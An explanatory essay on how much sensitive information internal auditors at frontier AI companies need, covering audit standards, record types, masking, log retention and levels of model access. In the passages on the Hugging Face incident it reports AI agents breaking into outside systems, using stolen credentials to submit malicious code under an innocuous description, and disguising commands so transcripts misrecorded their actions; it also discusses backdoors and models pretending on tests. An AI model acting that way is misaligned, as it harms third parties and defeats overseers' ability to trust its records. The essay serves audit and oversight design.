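# Auditors' access to sensitive information at frontier AI companies: depth of assurance against security

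## Internal audit and why frontier AI makes access difficult

Internal audit checks an organisation's risk management and controls independently of management, and reports to the board. Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have an internal audit function. At a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, this function would have to assess how well the company handles unusual risks, such as someone using its model to mount a cyberattack, its own tests missing a dangerous capability, or a thief copying the model. Auditors need evidence to judge this, but some of that evidence (training methods, results of dangerous-capability tests, details of the security around the model) could do great harm if it leaked. The company therefore has to decide how much its auditors may see, and the auditors have to decide what they can conclude from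 it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, defines internal auditing in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates and improves governance, risk management and control. A control is any action people take to manage a risk, such as requiring a second signature. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025 (riskcompliance.biz, *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2025). They apply whether a company employs its internal auditors or hires them from outside.

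### The third line

Most listed companies divide risk management according to the IIA's Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses to explain internal audit's role. The first line is the teams that make and run the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who help and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and tells the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

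An Anthropic job notice, listed on a job board in September 2026, gives a fair picture of a second line at an AI company. The security governance group it describes turns legal and voluntary obligations into controls and gathers evidence on how those controls perform. The new hire would also define control requirements "in partnership with Internal Audit". That arrangement needs some care, because an auditor who helped specify a control is badly placed to judge it later.

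Schuett argues that a board benefits from a third line, even when it already gets reports from the second, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out flaws in its method. The IIA protects the chief audit executive's independence by having the board authorise their appointment and removal, and by advising the board and the chief audit executive to meet at least once a year without management present. This independence is only partial, because the chief audit executive often reports to the chief executive on pay, budget and other administrative matters.

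People also use "internal audit" loosely, for any check that a company does on itself. A safety researcher who tests her employer's model is doing internal audit in this sense, but she belongs to the internal audit function only if she works independently of management and her findings go to the board. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation compares something with fixed criteria, as an accounting firm compares a company's accounts with an accounting standard. Model evaluation is narrower and measures what a model can do or tends to do. The research organisation METR, for example, has evaluated GPT-4 and Claude models for their developers. An internal auditor would check whether the company chose such tests well, ran them properly and acted on the results. Embedded evaluators come closest to internal auditors in what they may see, since they work inside the company with access close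 to an employee's. But they work for an outside organisation and are not part of the board's own audit function.

Few internal audits of AI companies are public, so much of the evidence about how access works in practice comes from reviews by outside bodies. These reviews are imperfect evidence about internal auditors, who answer to the board.

### What an auditor's conclusion claims

An audit produces assurance, which the IIA defines as a statement "intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence" in an organisation's processes, made by comparing them with set criteria. How much confidence the statement deserves depends on what the auditor examined.

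Suppose a company requires two people to approve any copying of its model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards. An auditor can ask two questions about this rule.

One question is whether the procedure would manage the risk if everybody followed it, which auditors call design effectiveness. The auditor reads the procedure and looks for gaps. For example, the person who requests a copy might also be allowed to act as one of the two approvers. The rule may not cover automatic backups, or the copies that engineers make when they move a model onto new servers. An administrator might be able to copy the files without triggering the procedure. Any of these gaps would make the design weak, however faithfully the staff comply.

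The auditor also tests operating effectiveness, which is whether the control worked in practice over the period under examination. For this she needs records as well as the procedure. She takes the list of copies made in, say, the last six months, matches each with its two approvals, and checks that the approvals came before the copy. She also has to check that the list is complete, probably by comparing it with records from the storage system, because a list of approved requests would omit an unauthorised copy.

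A company's security practices can differ widely from its documented policies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the credit agency Equifax. In 2017, Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. It could still have done well in an audit that reviewed only its documents.

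Auditors also distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Limited assurance is a lower level, which an auditor gives when the work or the evidence was narrower. The IIA ties the choice between them to the "nature, timing, and extent of procedures performed". Gomez and colleagues conclude that an auditor with less than some minimum of access can offer only limited assurance.

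The level of assurance is separate from the type of effectiveness, though the two are easily confused. An auditor who has read the full two-person procedure, but has seen only a few copy records chosen by the security team, might give reasonable assurance that the design is sound and limited assurance that it works in practice. If she reported only that she had "audited weight security", readers could not tell that her assurance differed between the two.

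### The rule on access

The IIA expects a company's board and senior management to enable internal audit's "unrestricted access to the data, records, information, personnel, and physical properties" that are "necessary to fulfill the internal audit mandate". The IIA treats an attempt by management to restrict that access as a possible impairment of internal audit's independence, and the chief audit executive must tell the board about such impairments.

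Internal audit's "unrestricted" access extends only to what its mandate requires, and the board sets that mandate in a charter, which may confine internal audit to part of the company. The IIA also classes this access as an "essential condition", which the board and management are supposed to provide. But the chief audit executive may agree with them that a particular condition is unnecessary, provided that she documents the reasons and whatever compensates for its absence. If she disagrees, she may conclude that the function cannot conform to the standards at all.

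The duties to protect information have fewer such exceptions. Auditors "must manage the risk of exposing or disclosing information inadvertently", must follow the company's security policies, and must not disclose confidential material to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. The chief audit executive must hold everyone who assists the function, including hired specialists, to the same requirements. The IIA also recommends that the executive "periodically assess and confirm internal auditors' needs for access", and that the company revoke digital permissions when auditors no longer need them.

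That last recommendation comes close to need-to-know, the rule that a person sees a piece of information only if a defined task requires it. The two halves of the standards can plausibly be read together to mean that the audit function is entitled to whatever information its work requires, while each auditor gets only what her own part of the work requires. On this reading, a company that lets only two of its ten auditors see a sensitive log does not break the access rule, as long as those two can do the job.

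Still, the IIA wrote for ordinary companies. Its examples of confidential information include salaries and personnel records, and the consequences it gives for mishandling such information are reputational damage and fines. The safeguards it mentions include passwords and encryption. This guidance also applies to AI companies, but it assumes that the company can survive a leak and pay for it.

### Where the rule meets the weights

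Gomez and colleagues include a sample risk register, the kind of list auditors use to decide what to examine. "Model weights exfiltrated by state actor" is rated 15, tied for the highest in the sample with catastrophic cyberattack and help with weapons development. The ratings are illustrative, but theft of the weights would be near the top of any sensible list, and an internal auditor who sets priorities by risk would want to look at it early.

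Giving an auditor access can increase the risk of weight theft, which is one of the risks under audit. Weights can be stolen through a person or an account with legitimate access, and the auditor becomes one more such person with one more such account. An auditor who counts the cash in a bank's vault also has to enter the vault, but the bank will notice if money is missing afterwards, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Schuett notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and the same presumably holds for stolen weights.

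Refusing access would leave the board with only management's word on one of the gravest risks the company runs, a situation that internal audit exists to prevent. Schuett cites a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, which suggested that frontier developers could not, at that time, defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. That finding makes an independent check on security more valuable, but also makes each extra point of entry more worrying.

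The severity of the conflict depends on what the auditor needs to read. To test the two-person rule, she needs approval records and copy logs, but not access to the model weights. An attacker could still use those records to learn where the files are and whose approval to steal. Gomez and colleagues treat even written procedures as moderately sensitive, because knowing how a control works can help someone get around it. Keeping the auditor away from the weights therefore removes the most serious risk but leaves a smaller one.

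### The case for having internal auditors at all

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that frontier AI developers should have an internal audit function, though these risks might lead a company to prefer going without one. He notes that frontier AI risks are hard to assess and that the methods for assessing them are new, so some of a developer's practices will probably be flawed. He argues that some of these flaws will go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.

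Schuett's most detailed example is dangerous-capability testing. A developer may never test for some capability, and laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The testers often built the model themselves and have reasons to play down bad news. Tests that look only at behaviour would fail if a model learned to pretend. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. With enough technical skill, they could also test for deception themselves. Schuett applies similar reasoning to the safety frameworks in which developers, at the time he wrote, had promised to pause if their safeguards fell short. A pause would be so expensive that the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, so somebody without that incentive should check them.

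Schuett also expects internal audit to keep the board better informed. He cites the late 2023 crisis in which OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell what internal audit would have changed in that case, so the episode mainly shows how much can depend on what directors know. Internal audit could also receive whistleblower reports. It is independent enough for staff to trust but still inside the company, which limits the spread of dangerous details.

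Schuett also acknowledges limitations. Internal audit adds friction and may delay releases. Senior management can capture it through informal influence, whatever its charter says. Its value also depends on people who understand both auditing and AI, and there seem to be few of them. He thinks these problems are manageable and do not outweigh the benefits. The empirical support comes from other industries, where studies have found that internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This association may partly arise because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors, and it is unclear how well it carries over to AI developers.

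He does not list leaks among the limitations of internal audit. When he mentions confidentiality, he counts it in favour of internal audit, because the auditors are insiders. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues, from Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme in London, asked how a frontier company could set up the function in practice: which risks it should cover, who should staff it, how often it should carry out audits and, most relevant here, "What information should internal auditors access?" They also had a regulatory reason to ask, because Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories allocate responsibility for assessing their own risk processes but leaves them free to choose who does the work.

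The paper argues that the information auditors need depends on the claim they want to make. It also argues against treating access as all or nothing. A company can limit and monitor what its auditors see, and where even that is too dangerous, the auditors should say that their assurance is limited and explain why. This seems right, but the argument rests on professional standards and published outside reviews, not on a report of what happened when a frontier company's internal auditors tried it.

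### Which companies have one in late 2026

When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have unpublished structures or call them something else.

Anthropic now has an internal audit team. The job notice *Head of IT SOX* places the post in an "Internal Audit SOX team", and *Head of Business Controls* describes an "Internal Audit team" and work on financial audit as the company heads "toward an IPO", its first sale of shares to the public. Both notices mention section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which concerns controls over financial reporting. The work they describe is recognisably internal audit, but it is about whether investors can trust the accounts. Some of the skills would transfer to security, because testing who can change a billing system is much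 like testing who can copy a file of weights. However, the notices are no evidence that anyone on the team tests access to weights.

No charter for the team, name of a chief audit executive, or audit plan covering safety has come to light. Outsiders know more about the board that a chief audit executive would report to. Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October 2026, and International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* cites media reports that point to a Nasdaq debut in the second half of November. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, according to the filing, a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Such a board might be unusually willing to listen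 to an internal auditor in dispute with management, but this is a guess based on its structure, and no known case supports it.

Less is public about the other developers. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June and may list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Meta is a listed company, and so is Google DeepMind's parent. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and SpaceX has also gone public. Since internal audit is standard at listed firms, these listed companies very likely have it. No known public charter or report shows internal auditors at any of the four developers examining weight security or dangerous-capability tests.

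Even if a frontier AI company is listed on a stock market, its internal auditors may review only its accounts. Exchange rules can require a company to have an internal audit function, but under the IIA's standards the board approves the function's mandate, which can be limited to the accounts.

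## Which records an auditor needs for which claim

Before asking for any records, an auditor should write down the claim she is testing and work out the least evidence that could show it to be false. If she starts with the records, she will probably ask for everything that looks relevant. That increases the damage a leak could do, and she may still lack the file that would have settled the question.

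An auditor does not have to see a model's weights to check a company's claim that it released the same version it had put through its safety tests, although Gomez and colleagues list this as a test that uses unreleased weights. She can compare the hashes of the two versions' files. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. She should watch someone calculate both hashes, because if she receives one by email, she has to trust management that it is correct. Companies may also compress a model before release, which changes the hash for an innocent reason, and she then needs a record of the compression step as well.

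Some claims are too vague for an auditor to know which records would test them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that key commitments in a company's safety framework may be subjective. One option they describe is to break each commitment into objectives and each objective into controls, which the reviewer marks as implemented or not. Their example is the objective that a safety case (a company's written argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. One of its five controls is to maintain an "incident escalation protocol for on-call engineer". The reviewer could mark this control after reading the protocol, but a board would probably also want to know whether engineers follow it, which is a separate claim that needs different records. If nobody can say what would count as breaking a commitment,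 the auditor should report that she could not test it.

### The four types of information

Homewood and colleagues divide the information an outside reviewer might use into structural, procedural, operational and technical types. Gomez and colleagues adapted this scheme to internal audit.

Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, the safety framework, board minutes and signed statements by management. Much of it is public or nearly so, though Homewood and colleagues give board minutes a medium confidentiality rating. An auditor uses it to find out who is responsible for which decision and what there is to audit. Gomez and colleagues consider it the clearest case for unrestricted access, because a leak would mainly hurt the company's reputation, while an auditor without it cannot plan her work properly. On its own, it is only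 evidence of intent. An organisation chart may show that the safety team can veto releases, but not whether the team has ever been allowed to do so.

Procedural information covers the written steps for carrying out a policy, system documentation, and evaluation methods. It lets an auditor judge whether a control is well designed, which is sometimes all the claim requires. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether an attacker could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous through further training. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR was able to recommend changes to the method using only documentation, without access to the model's weights. Procedural information is moderately sensitive, but without it, an auditor can assess only policy statements, which are often too general for gaps to be visible.

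Operational information shows what staff actually do. It includes interviews, incident records, internal messages and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Reading the procedures would not have revealed this. The sensitivity is medium to high, because such records can expose the shortcuts people take under pressure. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

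Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes evaluation results, system logs, training methods, code and weights. Homewood and colleagues rate every technical source as highly confidential except querying a model through its public interface. An auditor needs technical records to check automated controls, because a log entry may be the only evidence that a permission system blocked someone. An audit of governance depends much less on these records. Gomez and colleagues conclude that an auditor without technical information can give no assurance about the model itself and only weak assurance about the systems around it.

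Policies are evidence of intent and procedures are evidence of design, but only operational and technical records can show that a control worked. For example, the safety framework might promise prompt escalation, and the escalation protocol might give a phone number and a deadline, but neither document would show whether the engineer on duty responded to alerts.

The four types are less useful for deciding what an auditor may see. Homewood and colleagues count internal reports about an incident as procedural and rate their confidentiality as low, whereas Gomez and colleagues count incident records as operational and treat their confidentiality as medium to high. Both papers mention logs under procedural information and system logs under technical information. Homewood and colleagues also class an approval email as procedural, although it records something that happened and can help to show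 that a control worked on that occasion. A company that gave auditors access to its "procedural information" would therefore be showing them quite different records depending on which paper's list it followed, so it would do better to decide record by record.

### The contested records

Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative list of thirteen kinds of evidence, each with an example of a test. Most of the entries are full records, but many of the tests could work with less.

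For training data, one test uses lineage records, which document where the data came from and what the company did to it. The auditor traces a worrying output back through the pipeline to its source and checks whether a filter should have removed that source. This is probably hard, because a model's answer may draw on many documents. An easier test starts from the filters and checks that they removed known kinds of harmful content. For this test, the auditor has to examine what got through as well as the number of documents removed, since a filter that removed 40,000 documents may have missed another 4,000.

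An auditor can check claims about training data without taking a copy of it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over a developer's training data, for instance to count similar incidents during training. An internal auditor could run such a search on the company's own machines and take away only the counts and a few extracts to check that the classifier works. If the claim is only about where the data came from, such as that the company used no customer conversations, lineage metadata is enough if it covers all the data.

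An auditor needs evaluation logs because a low score on a dangerous-capability test is ambiguous. It may mean that the model lacks the capability, that the testers gave it too few attempts, or that the software crashed. Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that the testers used rigorous elicitation, which means trying hard to bring the capability out. The settings of a test run show how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. To see why the model failed, the auditor needs the raw transcripts, which record step by step what it did and, where available, its written reasoning.

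Raw transcripts can be incomplete, and the best public account of this problem comes from an outside review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had used without permission. To check the transcripts for completeness, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the action that posted each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that most transcripts had small gaps, so they captured only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. An internal auditor could use the same method wherever a second record of the same activity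 exists.

Roughly 7% of the transcripts were also false in places, because agents had disguised commands so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small experiments of this kind, all easy to spot. Still, an auditor can no longer assume that a transcript accurately records what a model did, and for important actions she would want a log from a separate system that the model cannot write to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logs that capture an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. It also recommends that companies using agents make their logs tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a visible trace.

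A summary of evaluations is enough if the claim is that testing took place. To check that the company ran all its tests before each release, an auditor needs a list of runs with dates, model versions and numbers of attempts. Summaries are riskier when the claim is about what the model did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly with auditors. METR had access to its transcripts, but they were so long that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, with uneven results. In one case, the transcripts showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the AI-written analysis failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. An auditor who relies on such summaries should at least be able to check some of them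 against the originals.

Red-team reports are records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and they may contain attacks that still work. Gomez and colleagues propose that the auditor read the attacks and verify that the company fixed the root cause rather than only blocking the particular prompts. For that she needs the text of the attacks, or someone she trusts who can write variations on them and test whether they succeed. To check that the company dealt with every severe finding before release, she needs only a list of the findings with the severity, fix date and retest result for each, which would contain no prompts that an attacker could reuse. Even when she needs the attack itself, the company can usually remove the model's harmful answer (a synthesis route for a toxin, for example) and leave a specialist's rating of how dangerous it was.

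Access logs for weights are already mostly metadata. They record which account opened or copied which file, when, and to where. The auditor can use them to match each copy with its approvals, such as those required by the two-person rule, or to check that accounts stopped working when their owners left the company. The company can replace file paths and server names with codes, as long as each one keeps the same code throughout.

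Whether she can trust such a log depends on how the company produces it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs, which programmers write to find faults and which may omit events, from audit records, which have a fixed structure, are complete by design and are tamper-evident. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed system for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the European Union's AI Act, counts a log as deficient if it lacks fields such as the time or the operator's identity, or if staff record events only by hand or by sampling. The same checks would suit a log of access to weights. Tampering is a practical concern. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator permissions by 19 July on a group of machines running the software that held the message board, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July that METR used.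 METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the entries, but could not rule it out.

Incident records let an auditor check that the company responded to a failure, for example by updating the model or tightening a control. Dates, severity ratings and links to the resulting changes are enough to show that it did. The auditor needs the full account, including the analysis of causes, to judge whether the response was right. Gomez and colleagues also include near misses, in which a control detected and blocked an attack. These are valuable because a year without a theft is weak evidence of security if nobody tried to steal anything. Details of a blocked attack can still be sensitive because the attacker may have come close to succeeding, but the auditor can often start with a list of which control stopped which attempt and ask for the details of a few.

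Gomez and colleagues ask for unredacted board minutes to check whether the company ever released a model despite unresolved safety concerns or recorded dissent. This seems right, because summaries easily omit dissent. The company could reasonably remove unrelated items such as acquisitions or pay, as long as the auditor sees the full agenda and the executives who proposed the release don't make the cuts. Agendas and dates alone would be enough for the weaker claim that the board discussed safety before each release. Minutes often record decisions without the arguments behind them, so an auditor who finds no dissent in them should also interview the directors.

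### An example: escalating serious incidents on time

Suppose a company's policy requires the on-call engineer to tell the head of security about any serious incident within 24 hours of detecting it. Management claims that staff met this deadline for every serious incident between January and June. One late or missing report would make the claim false, so the auditor looks for one.

The auditor first has to settle what counts as a "serious" incident, because the definition determines which incidents she will examine. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting requirement, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an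 evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a similar gap in the AI Act. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the main model behind the break-in was an internal research model. If a company's policy borrowed either definition, its list of serious incidents might well omit a break-in like this, and the company could truthfully claim a perfect record.

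The result also depends on what counts as "detecting" an incident. The behaviour that led to the break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that it missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own infrastructure on the 19th, and on the 20th it realised that the Hugging Face breach was part of the same incident. A report to the head of security on the morning of the 21st would be on time if detection is dated to the 20th, but weeks late if it is dated to the first warning sign. When a policy doesn't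 define detection, the auditor should record both the time of the first alert and the time when someone recognised an incident, and report both delays.

For the test itself she needs:

- the version of the policy that was in force at the time
- the register of incidents, including those that staff closed or downgraded
- the original alerts from the monitoring systems
- the edit history of each incident's ticket
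- the messages or call records by which staff escalated it

The auditor begins by checking the register, because an engineer who did not escalate an incident may not have registered it either. She takes the alerts from the monitoring systems, or a sample if there are too many, and checks that staff either registered each one or noted why they dismissed it. Next she rereads the incidents that staff rated as minor, paying most attention to those whose rating was lowered around the deadline. She then calculates the time between detection and escalation for every serious incident, using times that a system recorded automatically, since an engineer who fills in a form the following week can enter any time. Finally she confirms that the head of security received each escalation message.

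The times have to be precise enough to check the deadline. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Such reconstructed times could be adequate for a 24-hour deadline, but probably not for a 15-minute one.

Much of the sensitive content in these records is irrelevant to the timing, so the company can mask it by hiding some fields or replacing them with codes and leaving the rest readable. Homewood and colleagues note that masking and redaction reduce the risk of exposing personal data or trade secrets but require extra time and coordination.

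| Field | Can the company mask it? |
| --- | --- |
| Names of staff | Yes, if each person keeps the same code and the job title stays visible |
| Names of customers and affected companies | Yes, with consistent codes |
| Exploit details, prompts and model outputs | Yes for the timing, but someone on the audit team needs enough to check the severity |
| Severity rating and every change to it | No |
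| Times of detection and escalation, with time zone | No |
| Links between alerts, tickets and messages | No, though codes can replace the original numbers |

Some masking that looks harmless would defeat the test. If the company removed the hours and left only the dates, the auditor could not tell an incident detected at 00:10 on Monday and escalated at 00:05 on Tuesday from one detected at 09:00 on Monday and escalated at 17:00 on Tuesday. The first met the 24-hour deadline by five minutes, and the second missed it by eight hours. The company could instead shift all the times in an incident by the same secret amount, which would preserve the delay. But then the auditor could no longer match the incident to the original alerts to check that the register is complete.

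The incident description is the hardest field to handle. An auditor who cannot read it has to accept the severity rating, and a security team that missed a deadline can hide the failure by calling the incident minor. One option is for a single cleared auditor to read the descriptions and rate the severity while her colleagues check the times using masked records. The security team should not do this rating, because the audit is testing its performance.

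### Records that no longer exist

Access does not help an auditor if the company has not kept the relevant records. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company's incident logs contain too little of the surrounding conversations to establish what went wrong, because a routine deletion schedule removed key data before anyone investigated. They rate the finding medium risk. Even unrestricted access to every system in the company would not have allowed the auditor to reconstruct the incident.

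*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which 79% of failures could be diagnosed with complete logs of a system's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs, and none without logs. The exact figures depend on the experiment's design and may not carry over to a real company. But partial logs plausibly lose a large share of the diagnostic value, because an investigator has to follow a chain of events and one missing link can stop her.

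Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping flagged conversations for longer, and give 90 days as an example. This may be enough for the company's own investigators but is too short for an annual audit, which the same paper describes as typical for high-risk areas. An auditor who arrives in January to review the previous year would find flagged conversations only from October onwards. The six-month minimum that *ComplianceAtlas* takes from Article 19 of the AI Act would cover half the year, but that article concerns systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it may not apply to a developer's internal research at all. A 90-day limit can also be too short for investigators. Logs from mid-May 2026, when the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in was emerging, would have expired in mid-August, before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

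Keeping everything for years would be risky, because old conversations contain personal data and old attack transcripts are worth stealing. A company can avoid most of this risk by keeping some kinds of records longer than others. It can delete ordinary conversations on the usual schedule but suspend deletion for anything linked to an incident until internal audit has finished with it. It can keep times, severity ratings and model versions for longer, since they take up little space and reveal less, and they are most of what the escalation test needs. The auditor should ask for the oldest surviving record of each kind before she agrees on the period her audit will cover.

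## How much access to the model itself an auditor needs

The escalation test concerns what staff did, so an auditor can run it using only records. Other claims are about the model, such as that it could not help a novice make a weapon, or that it does not lie to its users. People often say that testing these claims requires "access to the weights", a phrase that can mean four things.

The auditor could hold a copy of the weights and run it anywhere. Without seeing the weights, she could record the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of its network produces as it processes text. She could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she chooses. Or she could write a test, have the company approve it, and receive only the results after somebody else has run it.

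An auditor rarely needs her own copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) matches testing techniques to the access each requires. All ten of the techniques it lists for testing the model itself, from simple test questions to fine-tuning, are possible with "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. Copying the weights is the only entry on the list that requires more access to the model. With a copy, an outside auditor would not have to trust that the company's machines were running her tests as specified. An internal auditor would gain little, because she would have to keep her copy on the company's machines anyway.

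An auditor who can read a model's internal states may be able to copy the model. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights probably reveals little, but that the products of weights and activations might let somebody reconstruct the weights. A company therefore can't protect its model just by hiding the weights and allowing access to everything else.

The table gives the least access that could plausibly answer some common audit questions.

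| Audit question | Least access needed |
| --- | --- |
| Did the company run its planned tests before every release? | None to the model, only records of the runs |
| Who has copied the weights? | None to the model, only access logs |
| Does the released product refuse to help with a weapon? | Querying the product |
| Is a reported test score correct? | Having someone outside the evaluation team rerun part of the test |
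| What could the model do if an attacker got round its safeguards? | Querying a version without safeguards |
| Could further training bring out a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning, on the company's machines |
| Does the model say things it internally represents as false? | Reading internal states, if a reliable detector exists |

### What each step of access adds

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, but she may still see far more than a customer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts several extras as black-box access, such as the model's raw reasoning, versions saved during training, and the option of switching off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Another is a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

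Access to a helpful-only version of the model and to its raw reasoning helps an auditor explain a low score. A model that fails a question about pathogens may be unable to answer it, or it may be refusing. The helpful-only version would probably answer if it could, and the raw reasoning may show that the model worked out the answer and then withheld it. An auditor who can query only the public product learns whether its safeguards held against her prompts, but little about what the model could do without those safeguards.

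Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings, such as token probabilities, or partial control over them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token it could choose next. Suppose a model would pick the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is 0.999^*n*, so an auditor who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With token probabilities, she could read the 0.001 probability from a single query. The advantage shrinks for long answers, which the model can word in many ways, and for models that reason before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning in that attempt.

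Fine-tuning shows what a model could do if an attacker trained it further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. They treat fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an auditor's own examples as grey-box and reserve white-box for choosing the loss function, the formula whose value training reduces. Because the labels vary, an audit plan should specify the operations it requires as well as whether access is grey-box or white-box.

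White-box access means full access to the model's weights and internal states (activations), including gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each input or internal value would raise or lower some quantity, such as the probability that the model complies with a harmful request. The auditor can use the gradient to search towards an input that makes the model fail, rather than rely on trial and error. Activations help her find out whether the model represents something that doesn't appear in its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on the larger model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a reply is a lie.

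### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. She can show that a failure exists by producing one, but no finite number of queries can show that there are none, unless she makes further assumptions. Ordinary tests also miss some failures. For instance, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

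"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that access to a model's internals, called "white-box" access, helps auditors test for failures. Gradients produce stronger attacks, fine-tuning can reveal dormant abilities, and a good enough understanding of the model's mechanisms would be evidence that a failure is absent. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. It concludes that the two kinds of access together allow much more scrutiny than queries alone, and that an audit report should state what access the auditor had.

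The point about finite queries still holds because it doesn't depend on any particular model. The evidence that white-box methods do better is weaker and older. The paper dates from January 2024, and much of its support comes from image classifiers, where gradients work well because an attacker can change a pixel slightly. Text is harder because words can't be changed in such small steps, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. It also reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box method on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. This shows that gradients are useful, but also that an auditor can benefit from them without white-box access to the audited model.

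One of the paper's examples, a test for whether a model panders to users' politics, looks less convincing for current models. The auditor could test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal states if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model's internal states will almost certainly reflect a political view that the user has stated, whether or not the model panders, so the test would rarely provide that reassurance.

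Newer experiments only partly support the general conclusion. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the first team had both, we can't tell from the game how much the weights contributed. Goyal and colleagues also cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which deception detectors that read internal states did only slightly better than black-box ones.

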